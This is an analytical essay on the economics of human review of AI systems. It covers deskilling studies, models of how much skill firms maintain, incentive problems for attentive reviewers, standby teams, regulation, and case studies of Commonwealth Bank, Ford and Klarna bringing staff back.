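Zhou's main worry is that the two groups of patients differed. The researchers adjusted for age, sex and other factors, but they did not report how long the doctors spent looking, which strongly affects what they find. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) adds that the number of adenomas per patient and the detection of advanced growths did not fall significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. The researchers' paper also has a corrigendum, according to Bauer (2026) in *The Institutional Window*.

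A Norwegian trial had a better design for this purpose because it measured doctors' performance before they had AI, while they used it and after it was removed. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies and counted the examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

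| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group did significantly better or worse after removal than before, but the trial is too small to rule out a moderate loss. For the experienced doctors, the lower end of the confidence interval corresponds to a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, and three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

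The doctors in both studies kept doing colonoscopies, so the studies show what happens to people who work with AI help. They give little evidence about reviewers who stop doing the work altogether, whose skills presumably fade faster.

Other experiments mostly concern people who are still learning. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) cites an experiment in which students who used GPT-4 freely for four 90-minute sessions scored 17% lower on an unassisted exam. A version that gave hints instead of answers removed the loss. *Brainrot* (2026) describes a study of 52 novice programmers by Shen and Tamkin, in which those with AI were not significantly faster and afterwards understood, read and debugged code less well. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Karny and colleagues that found no later loss.

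*The enrichment paradox* also fits a forgetting rate to each of four kinds of skill, and the fastest rate is about 25 times the slowest. Each rate is fitted to a single observed decline (the Polish result is one of them), so the rates are no more reliable than the studies behind them. If the eight-year rise in R above described the slowest-fading skill, the same rise would take about four months for the fastest-fading one.

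### How much skill a firm should maintain

A firm can slow skill loss by leaving some of the work with people. Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026), in *Managing the Human Fallback*, model a firm that chooses how much of a task to give to a worker who performs worse than a working AI system. Involving the worker lowers output today but maintains a skill the firm needs when the system fails.

In their model skill fades when the AI does the work, and grows when the worker stays involved and sometimes has to take over. The share of work that keeps skill constant is

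fading rate / (fading rate + learning rate × AI failure rate).

With the fading rate of 0.3 and learning rate of 0.5 that Singh and colleagues use in an illustration, a worker needs to stay involved in 57% of the work if the AI fails 45% of the time, 86% if it fails 10% of the time, and 98% if it fails 1% of the time. Workers practise taking over only when the AI fails, so a more reliable AI gives them less practice. Bauer, who runs a compliance consultancy, puts rates for particular occupations into the same formula and gets 92% for radiology and 75% for software development.

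These shares depend heavily on what people learn from. If they learned just as much by working beside a functioning AI system, the required share would be 37.5% at any failure rate. A firm can also give reviewers practice on old cases with known errors. So the formula is better evidence that reliable AI removes a source of practice than that people must keep doing 92% of radiology.

The firm in the model, though, doesn't try to keep skill constant but aims for a target that depends on how often it expects to need the worker. With the illustrative values, the AI completes half of a standard workload correctly in the first period, and the target is a worker who could complete 25% unaided. Workers below 22% stay fully involved and those above 29% do no practice, because the firm can build a modest fallback most cheaply by starting with low-skilled workers. If the expected failure rate in the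 next period drops from 35% to 30%, the target drops to 8%, and the firm lets everyone's skill fade. The size of the drop depends on the chosen wage curve, but the direction is general. A firm that expects better AI invests less in its reviewers, and R rises.

The results change when workers can leave. Singh and colleagues suppose that two firms pay the same wages, so workers favour the job that builds more skill. Practice then goes mostly to the strongest workers, who gain most from it and cost least to involve. But each firm can hire workers the other has trained. If workers care little about the skill a job builds, a firm maintains less skill than it would if nobody could leave. If they care a lot, it may maintain more, or one firm may train people whom the other then hires, even though the two firms are identical.

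The worker in this model takes over when the AI has visibly failed. A reviewer has the harder job of noticing a failure that looks like a success, so a firm probably needs its reviewers to be more skilled than the model's target.

### When reversing the change is not enough

Battu (2026), in *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity*, describes a worse possibility, in which skill fails to return even after people go back to their old way of working. The model follows a stock z, between 0 and 1, of an organisation's ability to diagnose and solve unfamiliar problems. With Battu's illustrative numbers, z changes at the rate

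4s·z²(1 − z) − (1 − s)z,

where s is the amount of exploratory work that people do. It is 0.85 without AI and falls to 0.25 at full AI use. The z² means that rebuilding is slow when little capacity is left, because learners need mentors, routines and some prior competence.

Without AI, capacity (z) settles at about 0.95. Once AI use passes 58% of its maximum, z declines towards zero whatever its starting level. If the organisation then gives up AI completely, z recovers only if it is still above 0.046. At full AI use, z takes 5.1 units of time to fall that far, where one unit is the time in which wholly unused capacity shrinks to 37% of its starting level. If one unit is two years, the organisation has about ten years to give up AI. If it only cuts AI use to 42% of the maximum, z must still be above 0.21, and it has less than six years.

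This hysteresis differs from Dixit's. His firm could pay R to get its reviewers back but chooses to wait. Battu's organisation doesn't recover even after it stops using AI, unless it spends extra on training or apprenticeships to lift z above the tipping point. A single firm can hire skilled people from elsewhere, so for it the tipping point amounts to a jump in R. If the whole occupation has passed the tipping point, there may be no skilled people left to hire.

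The result depends on one assumption about how fast capacity rebuilds. Battu notes that recovery would be smooth if rebuilding were relatively fastest at low capacity, and the numbers are not calibrated to any data. The model could be tested by bringing teams to the same final level of AI use through different routes and seeing whether their history affects how they handle new problems.

### Why attentive review gets dearer

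Reviewers who keep their jobs and their skills may still stop checking closely. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who call this problem the human-AI contracting paradox. When an AI system rarely errs, careful checking almost never changes the result, so the pay needed to motivate reviewers rises steeply. A firm might then sensibly delay adopting the better system, rely on AI alone, or choose a less reliable system that keeps people alert.

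Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that if reviewers are paid only for accuracy, the pay needed to keep them attentive grows without limit as AI errors become rarer. Suppose a reviewer's attention, from 0 to 1, is the chance of catching an error, and the effort costs the reviewer half the square of that attention. If the firm pays a bonus for each correct case, more attention helps only when the AI is wrong, so the reviewer chooses attention equal to the error rate times the bonus. To get attention of 0.5, the firm has to pay 5 per correct case at an error rate of 10%, 50 at 1% and 500 at 0.1%, although the effort costs the reviewer only 0.125 per case.

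Yin and colleagues propose planting errors. If the firm falsifies 5% of the AI's answers and pays a bonus of 10 for each one that the reviewer corrects, attention is again 0.5, and the bonuses cost 0.25 per case on average however good the AI is. Reviewers must not be able to tell planted errors from real ones, which Yin and colleagues acknowledge is difficult in practice. Planted errors would also give reviewers the practice they lose when the AI is reliable.

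The paradox depends on the rule that pay cannot be negative. At an error rate of 1%, a firm that could fine a reviewer 50 for each missed error would get the same attention for a modest wage. Few employees would accept such fines, although a professional who is personally liable for mistakes is in a similar position. People also check things out of conscience, which the model leaves out.

In the cut decision, this changes the saving but not the thresholds. The illustrative firm's saving of 1.3 already allows for the errors, worth 0.4 a year, that its reviewers prevent. If they lose interest and catch only a quarter of those errors, the saving rises to 1.6 and passes the cut threshold of 1.52. The firm would be right that its reviewers contribute little, though planting errors for a few tenths of a million a year might have been cheaper than replacing them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the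 Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes how this inattention develops with AI agents, which ask their users for approval so often that many stop reading the requests.

### Who becomes the next reviewer

Experienced reviewers learned by doing routine work as juniors. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) make a theoretical argument that a firm that automates entry-level tasks also stops producing the people who could later check the AI. They call this the "Missing Junior Loop". They add that experts who write down what they know to train AI systems help make themselves unnecessary. Both effects shrink the supply of reviewers at the time when, they argue, checking becomes the economy's scarce resource.

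Evidence that firms are hiring fewer juniors because of AI is mixed. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (Rost and Stephany, 2026) surveyed managers at 1,435 German firms, who expected AI to reduce hiring of experienced workers over the next two years and of entry-level workers by significantly more. The paper also reviews studies of actual employment. Some find a marked decline for young workers in exposed jobs, while others find none or find that remote work explains much of it. The managers surveyed were less willing to use AI in place of a junior when the work needed judgement, by 0.54 points on a five-point scale. Acting on that preference would preserve some training for juniors in the tasks where review matters most.

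If the loop does break, R will rise late and then quickly. A firm that stops training juniors today will notice nothing until its seniors retire. Training a replacement may then take five years, however much the firm is willing to pay. Each firm has little reason to prevent this, because the reviewers it trains can leave to work elsewhere.

### Standby as a laid-up ship

In their book, Dixit and Pindyck model an owner who can operate a ship, lay it up or scrap it. Laying it up stops the operating losses but requires yearly spending on maintenance, and returning it to sea costs less than buying a new ship. When freight rates fall, the owner first lays the ship up, and scraps it only if rates fall so far that a return is unlikely. If maintenance costs too much, the owner never lays the ship up and chooses only between operating and scrapping it.

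A firm's review team can be treated like the ship. As the saving from dropping review rises, the firm moves from full review to *standby*, where it employs some reviewers and maintains their skills but has them review little. If the saving rises further, the firm disbands the team. If the saving falls again, a firm with a standby team restores review sooner than one that has to build a new team.

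How much standby is worth depends on how likely the firm is to need it. Suppose that some event, such as a serious accident or a court ruling, could make it essential to restore review, and that its yearly probability is p. Standby holds R at 2. Without it, R rises by 1 a year to 10, as before. If the event comes after three years, standby saves 3, and if it comes after eight years or more, it saves 8. Weighing each date by its probability, and discounting, gives the yearly cost at which standby stops paying:

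p/(r + p) × (1 − e^(−8(r + p))).

| Yearly chance of needing review back | Highest yearly standby cost worth paying | Share of the reviewers' wages (1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.07 | 5% |
| 4% | 0.25 | 17% |
| 10% | 0.51 | 34% |

At a 4% chance, the firm could afford to keep one reviewer in six. If those reviewers check one case in six, they cost 0.25 in wages and about 0.03 in delay but prevent errors worth about 0.07. The net cost is roughly 0.22, which is low enough to justify keeping them on standby. Keeping the whole team in practice on the 86% of cases that Singh and colleagues' formula can require would not be worth the cost. A few people doing the full job are a better standby than many who each do a little of it occasionally, provided the few can train the rest.

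Keeping reviewers on standby is worth far less when the saving changes only gradually. In Dixit's slow-moving example, a firm with an R of 2 goes about 150 years on average before it wants review back. Holding R at 2 instead of 10 is then worth at most about 0.046 a year, or 3% of the wages. Standby protects against sudden bad news, so a firm that believes its saving can change only slowly will not pay for it.

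Singh and colleagues mention cheaper forms of practice: settings without AI, a minimum number of cases done by hand, and rules requiring people to commit to a judgement before they see the AI's answer. The oil company Shell requires early-career staff to frame a problem before using AI.

### Rules that move the thresholds

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, including some used for hiring and credit decisions. Mitchell and colleagues describe the Act as requiring overseers who can spot anomalies, avoid relying too much on the system, interpret its outputs, and override or reverse them. They object that such frameworks barely address whether anyone can do this at each decision. Because the duty concerns what overseers are able to do, a firm could try to meet it by having someone monitor the system without approving each decision.

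Rules of different kinds affect the two thresholds differently. The table uses the illustrative firm with a disbanded team and an R of 10.

| Rule | Cut threshold | Restoration threshold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.63 | 0.52 |
| Testing and paperwork costing 2 before each cut | 1.72 | 0.52 |
| Expected fines of 0.25 for each year without review | 1.97 | 0.70 |
| Duty to keep a fallback that costs 0.25 a year and holds R at 2 | 1.83 | 0.91 |
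| Review compulsory | never cut | always restore |

A hurdle before the cut protects existing reviewers but doesn't help bring back those who have already gone. Fines raise both thresholds. A fallback duty with the same yearly cost deters the first cut somewhat less than fines do, but it brings review back much sooner because it also stops R from rising.

A fallback duty is hard to enforce because AI makes everyone's output look equally competent, whatever their skill. To test that skill, an inspector would have to take the AI away or plant errors. Bauer considers whether a firm could instead show that it has kept its skill by promising to pay damages, since the promise costs a skilled firm less. But if a client can prove fault only half the time, the promised damages must be twice the loss, and common-law courts may refuse to enforce sums far above any legitimate interest. In Bauer's calibration,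 only British software development and British audit could support such promises, out of ten combinations of occupation and legal setting in common-law countries.

The EU has postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). If firms believe the new dates, the delay should lead few of them to remove review for the first time where doing so is expensive. A firm that removed review in October 2026 and had to restore it 14 months later would spend 4 on the pipeline and 2 on restoration, and would need to save more than 6 a year to come out ahead.

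The delay matters more to a firm that has already cut its reviewers. If the saving is 1.3 and its R stays at 2, the firm gains 0.3 for each extra year without review. If its R is rising by 1 a year, it should bring the reviewers back now, because waiting a year gains 0.3 but adds almost 1 to the cost of a restoration it can't avoid. A firm that overlooks this will wait until the deadline, when many other firms may also be hiring.

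Firms may also doubt that the dates will hold. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that review becomes permanently compulsory, even for firms that have already removed their reviewers. In Dixit's equations, this adds 10 percentage points to the discount rate, and adds 10% of R to the running cost because the firm may have to pay for restoration. With R at 2, the cut threshold rises from 1.52 to 2.07 and the restoration threshold from 0.71 to 0.78. This uncertainty widens the band from 0.81 to 1.29, almost entirely by discouraging first cuts. A rule that might bind only firms that still have reviewers would instead encourage them to make the first cut before it takes effect.

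## 2025 to 2026: what firms that brought people back show

If the cost of restoring human review explains why it is slow to return, a firm whose staff have not yet left should reverse a cut much faster than one that has to find lost skills again. Three companies that turned back to people after relying on AI provide a rough test. Commonwealth Bank of Australia (CBA), Australia's largest lender, kept 45 call-centre workers it had planned to dismiss. The carmaker Ford put about 350 experienced engineers on quality work, and Klarna, a Swedish payments company, began recruiting customer service staff again.

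### Three weeks at Commonwealth Bank

In June 2025 CBA put an AI "voice bot" on its customer phone line. The bot works out what each caller wants and passes the call to a suitable specialist, according to iTnews' *CBA AI 'voice bot' deployment linked to review of 45 roles*. In late July the bank confirmed it was cutting 45 jobs. IBTimes UK reports in *AI Layoffs Backfire as 32% of Bosses Rehire Roles* that the bank claimed the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. That would be the work of 45 people only if each took about nine calls a working day, which seems few for a call centre.

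Staff told the Finance Sector Union that calls were in fact increasing. The union says in *WIN* that managers were offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer the phones. It took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. On 21 August, after a three-week review and four days before the next hearing, the bank backed down. *CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot* (Crozier, 2025) quotes the bank's statement that the first assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations". The union says managers admitted they had not properly considered that the rise in calls would last for months. The 45 staff could keep their jobs, move elsewhere in the bank or leave with a payment.

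CBA's statement does not give the cost of the bot or the reversal. The investment of more than A$2 billion that Lahiri reports for Reuters covers all of the bank's operations, including frontline teams. The reversal must have been cheap, because the staff were still there. CBA also had about 220 open frontline roles in its retail division, so keeping 45 trained people probably cost it less than paying them to leave.

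In Dixit's model, CBA called off a first cut halfway through. It had paid for the bot but had not yet lost the staff, so it didn't need to find or retrain anyone. Almost any account of how firms behave, including Dixit's, would predict a quick reversal in that case.

CBA's reversal after three weeks was, if anything, quicker than option value suggests. If cutting and restoring together cost only a tenth of a year's running cost, and volatility is 10%, the approximate formula for small switching costs gives a band 0.18 wide. A firm should then tolerate a saving up to about 9% below its running cost before reversing. Either CBA found a larger shortfall or it had other reasons to act.

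The bank also kept its chatbot. Information Age's *AI drives fresh CommBank job cuts*, citing Bloomberg, reported in July 2026 that Nutun, an outsourcing company, had cut hundreds of people who answered CBA's online chat as AI took over more of the conversations. By May the chatbot was resolving almost nine in ten conversations without an employee. A firm that keeps its system after a reversal can make the next cut at little extra cost, and reducing a supplier's contract is usually cheaper than making its own staff redundant. In The Straits Times' *Top Australia bank CEO says AI will mean smaller teams*, chief executive Matt Comyn says that pretending AI won't shrink teams does not protect workers.

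### Three years at Ford

In June 2026 Ford told reporters it had hired 350 veteran engineers over the previous three years. Rogelberg (2026), in *Ford on why it hired 350 ‘gray beard’ engineers*, writes that they are a mix of former Ford employees and people from its suppliers. They run compulsory weekly design reviews, train junior staff and reprogram AI tools that were not working well. Chief operating officer Kumar Galhotra says in Transport Topics' *Ford Has Been Rehiring Quality Inspectors as AI Falls Short* that Ford had relied more and more on automated quality systems without getting the results it wanted. Charles Poon, who runs hardware engineering, says the company mistakenly thought that feeding its design requirements to an AI system would produce a good product.

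Ford's own statements do not support the account in some newspapers, such as IBTimes UK (*AI Backfires at Ford*), that it sacked engineers, replaced them with AI and begged them to return. In a statement quoted in Rosenholtz's *Ford Brings Back Veteran Engineers After AI Falls Short*, Ford says it added the engineers "through internal promotions or new talent". Ford's history of its quality programme (Ford, 2026) puts their number at roughly 300. It begins with the disruption of the pandemic and the growing complexity of cars that depend on software, and never mentions AI replacing engineers. The restoration cost was close to zero for engineers Ford promoted, because they had never left.

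A rough calculation suggests that hiring costs did not hold Ford back. If each engineer costs $200,000 a year, 350 of them cost $70 million. Recalls were costing Ford $4.8 billion a year by mid-2024, according to Rogelberg, so the engineers would pay for themselves by preventing about 1.5% of that. Even if finding and training them cost another $70 million, such a firm would be far below any plausible restoration threshold.

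Ford may have learned late that more review was justified, because design weaknesses cause recalls only after cars have been on the road for a while. Galhotra calls recalls a "lagging indicator" of quality. The losses may have arrived years after the decisions that caused them. People who have decades of experience with the right components are also scarce, and a company can't hire 350 of them in a month, however much it pays.

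Ford's hiring took three years, which is hard to compare with anything in the theory. Dixit's model predicts how long a firm will tolerate losses before it starts to pay for restoration, and it assumes the reviewers return as soon as the firm pays. To tell whether Ford waited, we'd need to know when its managers first doubted the automated checks.

Ford also replaced about two-thirds of the senior leaders in its engineering, supply and manufacturing divisions over the same few years. The timing is consistent with escalation of commitment, but equally consistent with the new leaders just knowing more about quality.

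The company has since risen from 15th in 2023 to first among mainstream brands in the 2026 J.D. Power survey of new cars, which covers the first three months of ownership. But it still recalls more cars than any other maker in America, and it expects more than $1 billion in warranty and materials costs this year. It also overhauled its software testing, brought suppliers into the design process earlier, and uses more than 1,000 AI cameras across 33 plants. With so many changes at once, it is hard to tell from the ranking how much the engineers contributed.

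### Klarna's partial return

Klarna had advertised that its AI assistant could match the capacity of hundreds of customer service agents. People Matters' *AI layoffs backfire* reports that chief executive Sebastian Siemiatkowski later acknowledged that the company had gone too far in using chatbots to cut costs, and that it resumed recruiting people in 2025. The chatbot still answers routine queries, while people handle unusual complaints, upset customers and cases where the chatbot cannot reliably decide what to do.

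Klarna had to recruit, so its restoration cost was probably higher than CBA's, but probably much lower per person than Ford's, because a new agent can learn customer service in weeks or months. To judge whether Klarna was slow to bring people back, we'd need to know what it spent on the assistant and on recruitment, and when its managers first saw service get worse.

The case is more useful for showing that automation need not be a single switch. Routine and difficult queries are two tasks with different savings, since a chatbot's mistakes on a difficult complaint cost more. A firm that removes people from both at once may find that the saving on difficult queries was below its restoration threshold from the start, while the saving on routine ones is still far above it. IBM has a similar division. Its human resources assistant resolves 94% of routine queries, IBTimes UK reports, and the rest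 still need a person.

IBM also plans to triple entry-level hiring in the United States in 2026. Its head of human resources, Nickle LaMoreaux, argued that without new juniors the company would have no pipeline of staff in three to five years. IBM is paying now to keep its restoration cost from rising later, although the hiring covers all of its work, not just the checking of AI systems.

### How well the cases fit

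| | Commonwealth Bank | Ford | Klarna |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the AI does | Sorts incoming calls | Inspects parts and supports design | Answers customers |
| What the people do | Answer calls | Audit designs and correct AI tools | Handle difficult queries |
| Where they came from | Still in their jobs | Former staff, suppliers, promotions | New recruits |
| Time taken | About three weeks | Three years of hiring | Recruiting again in 2025 |
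| Did the firm keep the AI? | Yes | Yes, alongside the engineers | Yes, for routine queries |

The CBA and Klarna cases are about replacing labour and not about human review. Their staff serve the customers whom the system passes on, but they don't check its answers to everyone else. Ford's engineers come closer to human review because they audit designs before production and correct the AI tools, but they don't approve each camera-based decision on the assembly line.

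CBA brought people back quickly and Ford slowly, as the theory predicts. But a guess about which of two firms will be quicker has an even chance of being right, and these two differ in almost every other way. For example, a car takes years to design, whereas a bank can see within days how many people phoned.

Executives at all three companies explained their reversals as mistakes. They have some reason to prefer that explanation, since admitting an error sounds better than admitting defeat by a union, but the details at CBA support it. *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after Fair Work challenge* (2025) cites an Australian Financial Review report that the bank conceded workloads had increased. In Dixit's model, managers always know the true saving, so they can't make this kind of mistake. In practice, a firm has to discover the mistake before the restoration cost affects what it does.

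Outside pressure is a serious rival explanation at CBA. The bank gave way days before a tribunal hearing, and The Straits Times reported that union pressure forced the change. Such a dispute works like a fine for each year without staff, so it raises the restoration threshold. Union pressure can't explain Ford, where the warning came from recalls. The idea that managers stubbornly defend their own decisions doesn't fit either, since Comyn and Siemiatkowski both reversed course and kept their jobs.

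Unprofitable automation seems unlikely to explain the rehiring in general, because all three firms kept their AI systems. They had misjudged how many people, and which people, the systems could replace. In some cases, AI may not have been the real reason for the cuts. In a survey reported by NJBIA, a New Jersey business association, most companies admitted that they had described layoffs or slower hiring as AI-driven because that explanation is better received. Only 9% said that AI had fully replaced certain roles. A firm that cuts jobs to save money, blames AI, and then hires again when business improves has not reversed any automation.

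### Firms that make no announcement

CBA, Ford and Klarna are known because they brought people back. A firm that considers restoring review and decides to wait has nothing to announce, and the theory implies that there are many such firms. The earlier example with 40% volatility gives an idea of how many. In that example, a firm restores review when the saving falls to about 0.55, while the threshold under the static test is 0.92. The table tracks a large number of identical firms that all cut review on the same day.

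| Years since the cut | Have restored review | Saving below 0.92, but still without review | Average time taken by those that restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4% | 10% | 1.6 years |
| 5 | 27% | 10% | 3.2 years |
| 10 | 53% | 5% | 5.2 years |
| In the end | 100% | none | 16 years |

Reversals that happen within two years of the cut take 1.6 years on average, but the average for all reversals is ten times as long, so looking only at the early ones can make firms seem quick to correct themselves. For every firm that has reversed by the two-year mark, more than two others would fail the static test but are still right to wait before bringing people back. Most firms that removed people because of AI did so only in the last few years, so the slow reversals have not had time to happen.

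Reporters make this worse by favoring reversals where the firm announced the cut, somebody objected, and the reversal came soon enough for a journalist to connect it to the cut. The CBA case met all three conditions. A firm that doesn't replace reviewers as they leave, then hires a few back in 2033, will probably never appear in an article about AI.

Some quick reversals also go unseen. The Washington Times (2026) reported in March that e-commerce and financial technology firms had quietly rehired some writers, engineers and customer service workers after customers complained. The share of firms that have brought people back could therefore be higher than the publicised cases suggest. But any count made this early will understate how long reversals take, because it will miss the slow ones.

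### Surveys of regret and rehiring

Surveys can reach firms that never announced anything. The two most quoted sources have a commercial interest in the subject. Robert Half is a recruitment firm that earns money when employers hire, and Orgvue sells workforce planning.

Robert Half's *Is the UK set for a wave of AI correction recruitment?* reports that 32% of American hiring managers who had cut a job "primarily because of AI" later refilled it or hired for a similar one, as did 34% in Canada. Robert Half wrote the questions and says an independent research firm ran the surveys. The American survey covered nearly 2,000 managers.

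The 32% is a share of only the managers who had cut positions. Robert Half's *The AI hiring paradox* puts it more loosely, saying that 3 in 10 employers eliminated positions after implementing AI and later added them back, which could be read as 3 in 10 of all employers. Many firms have cut nobody. TechSpot's *The AI boomerang effect* cites an October 2025 survey by the research firm Gartner, in which only 20% of 321 customer service leaders had reduced headcount because of AI. If the same share of Robert Half's managers had cut positions, 32% of that group would be about 6% of all the managers.

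Rehiring also has many causes. In the Canadian survey of 1,365 managers, reported in Canadian HR Reporter's *'AI correction hires' on the rise as Canadian employers reverse course*, the two most common reasons, at 38% each, were that AI needed more human oversight and quality control than expected, and that business demand had increased. The first is probably the best sign in any of these surveys that some firms are restoring human review. The second is not evidence against AI, since a growing firm needs more staff anyway.

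The ranking of reasons means little, because all eight lie between 33% and 38%. If a fifth of the managers had cut roles and 34% of those had rehired, about 93 people answered this question, which gives a margin of error of about 10 percentage points.

In Orgvue's 2025 survey of more than 1,000 senior business leaders, 39% had cut staff because of AI, and 55% of those said it was the wrong decision. People Matters' *Nearly 1 in 5 workers laid off due to AI are asked* gives a later Orgvue figure, from March 2026, that 32% of organisations that had dismissed workers because of AI had to rehire. The 23-point difference does not measure how many firms regret the cut but have not undone it, because the figures come from different surveys and some managers who rehired may well have had no regrets. Hysteresis could leave firms with cuts they regret but have not reversed, and so could stubborn managers.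 A survey that asked the same firms whether they regretted the cut, whether they had reversed it, and what reversing it would cost could begin to separate these possibilities.

Other surveys give very different answers. *Businesses rush to rehire staff after regretted AI-driven cuts* (Tilo, 2026) reports a Careerminds poll of 600 human resources professionals, in which 68% of the firms that made AI-led layoffs had already rehired for at least a quarter of the roles, twice Robert Half's figure. Everyone in the poll had made layoffs within the previous 12 months, so nearly all the reversals it found were quick.

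The rehiring rate is much lower when it counts people instead of firms. *Ряд корпораций возвращает уволенных ради ИИ сотрудников*, a Russian-language news report, cites the analytics company Visier as finding that about 5.3% of dismissed workers at 142 organisations got their jobs back. The report describes all 2.4 million people in the data as dismissed, but TechSpot describes them as workers at those companies, so the base for the percentage is unclear. A firm that dismisses 100 people and takes back five counts as a full reversal in Robert Half's survey, but as 5% in a count of people.

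One survey bears on what bringing people back might cost. In June and July 2026, SHL, a company that sells hiring tools, questioned more than 1,000 workers in each of the United States and Britain. Nearly one in five of the Americans said they had lost a job to AI and the employer had then asked them back. Across the whole American workforce, that would be more than 30 million people, which is hard to believe, so the survey's other answers also need caution.

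Of the Americans, 6.6% would refuse to go back on any terms. Nearly half would want a significant pay rise, and 43% would want written guarantees of job security. If former reviewers ask for the same, a lasting pay rise would increase what the firm saves each year by doing without them, so it would have less reason to call them back. A written guarantee would make any later cut more expensive. Like severance pay, it would therefore delay both the return of review and the next cut.
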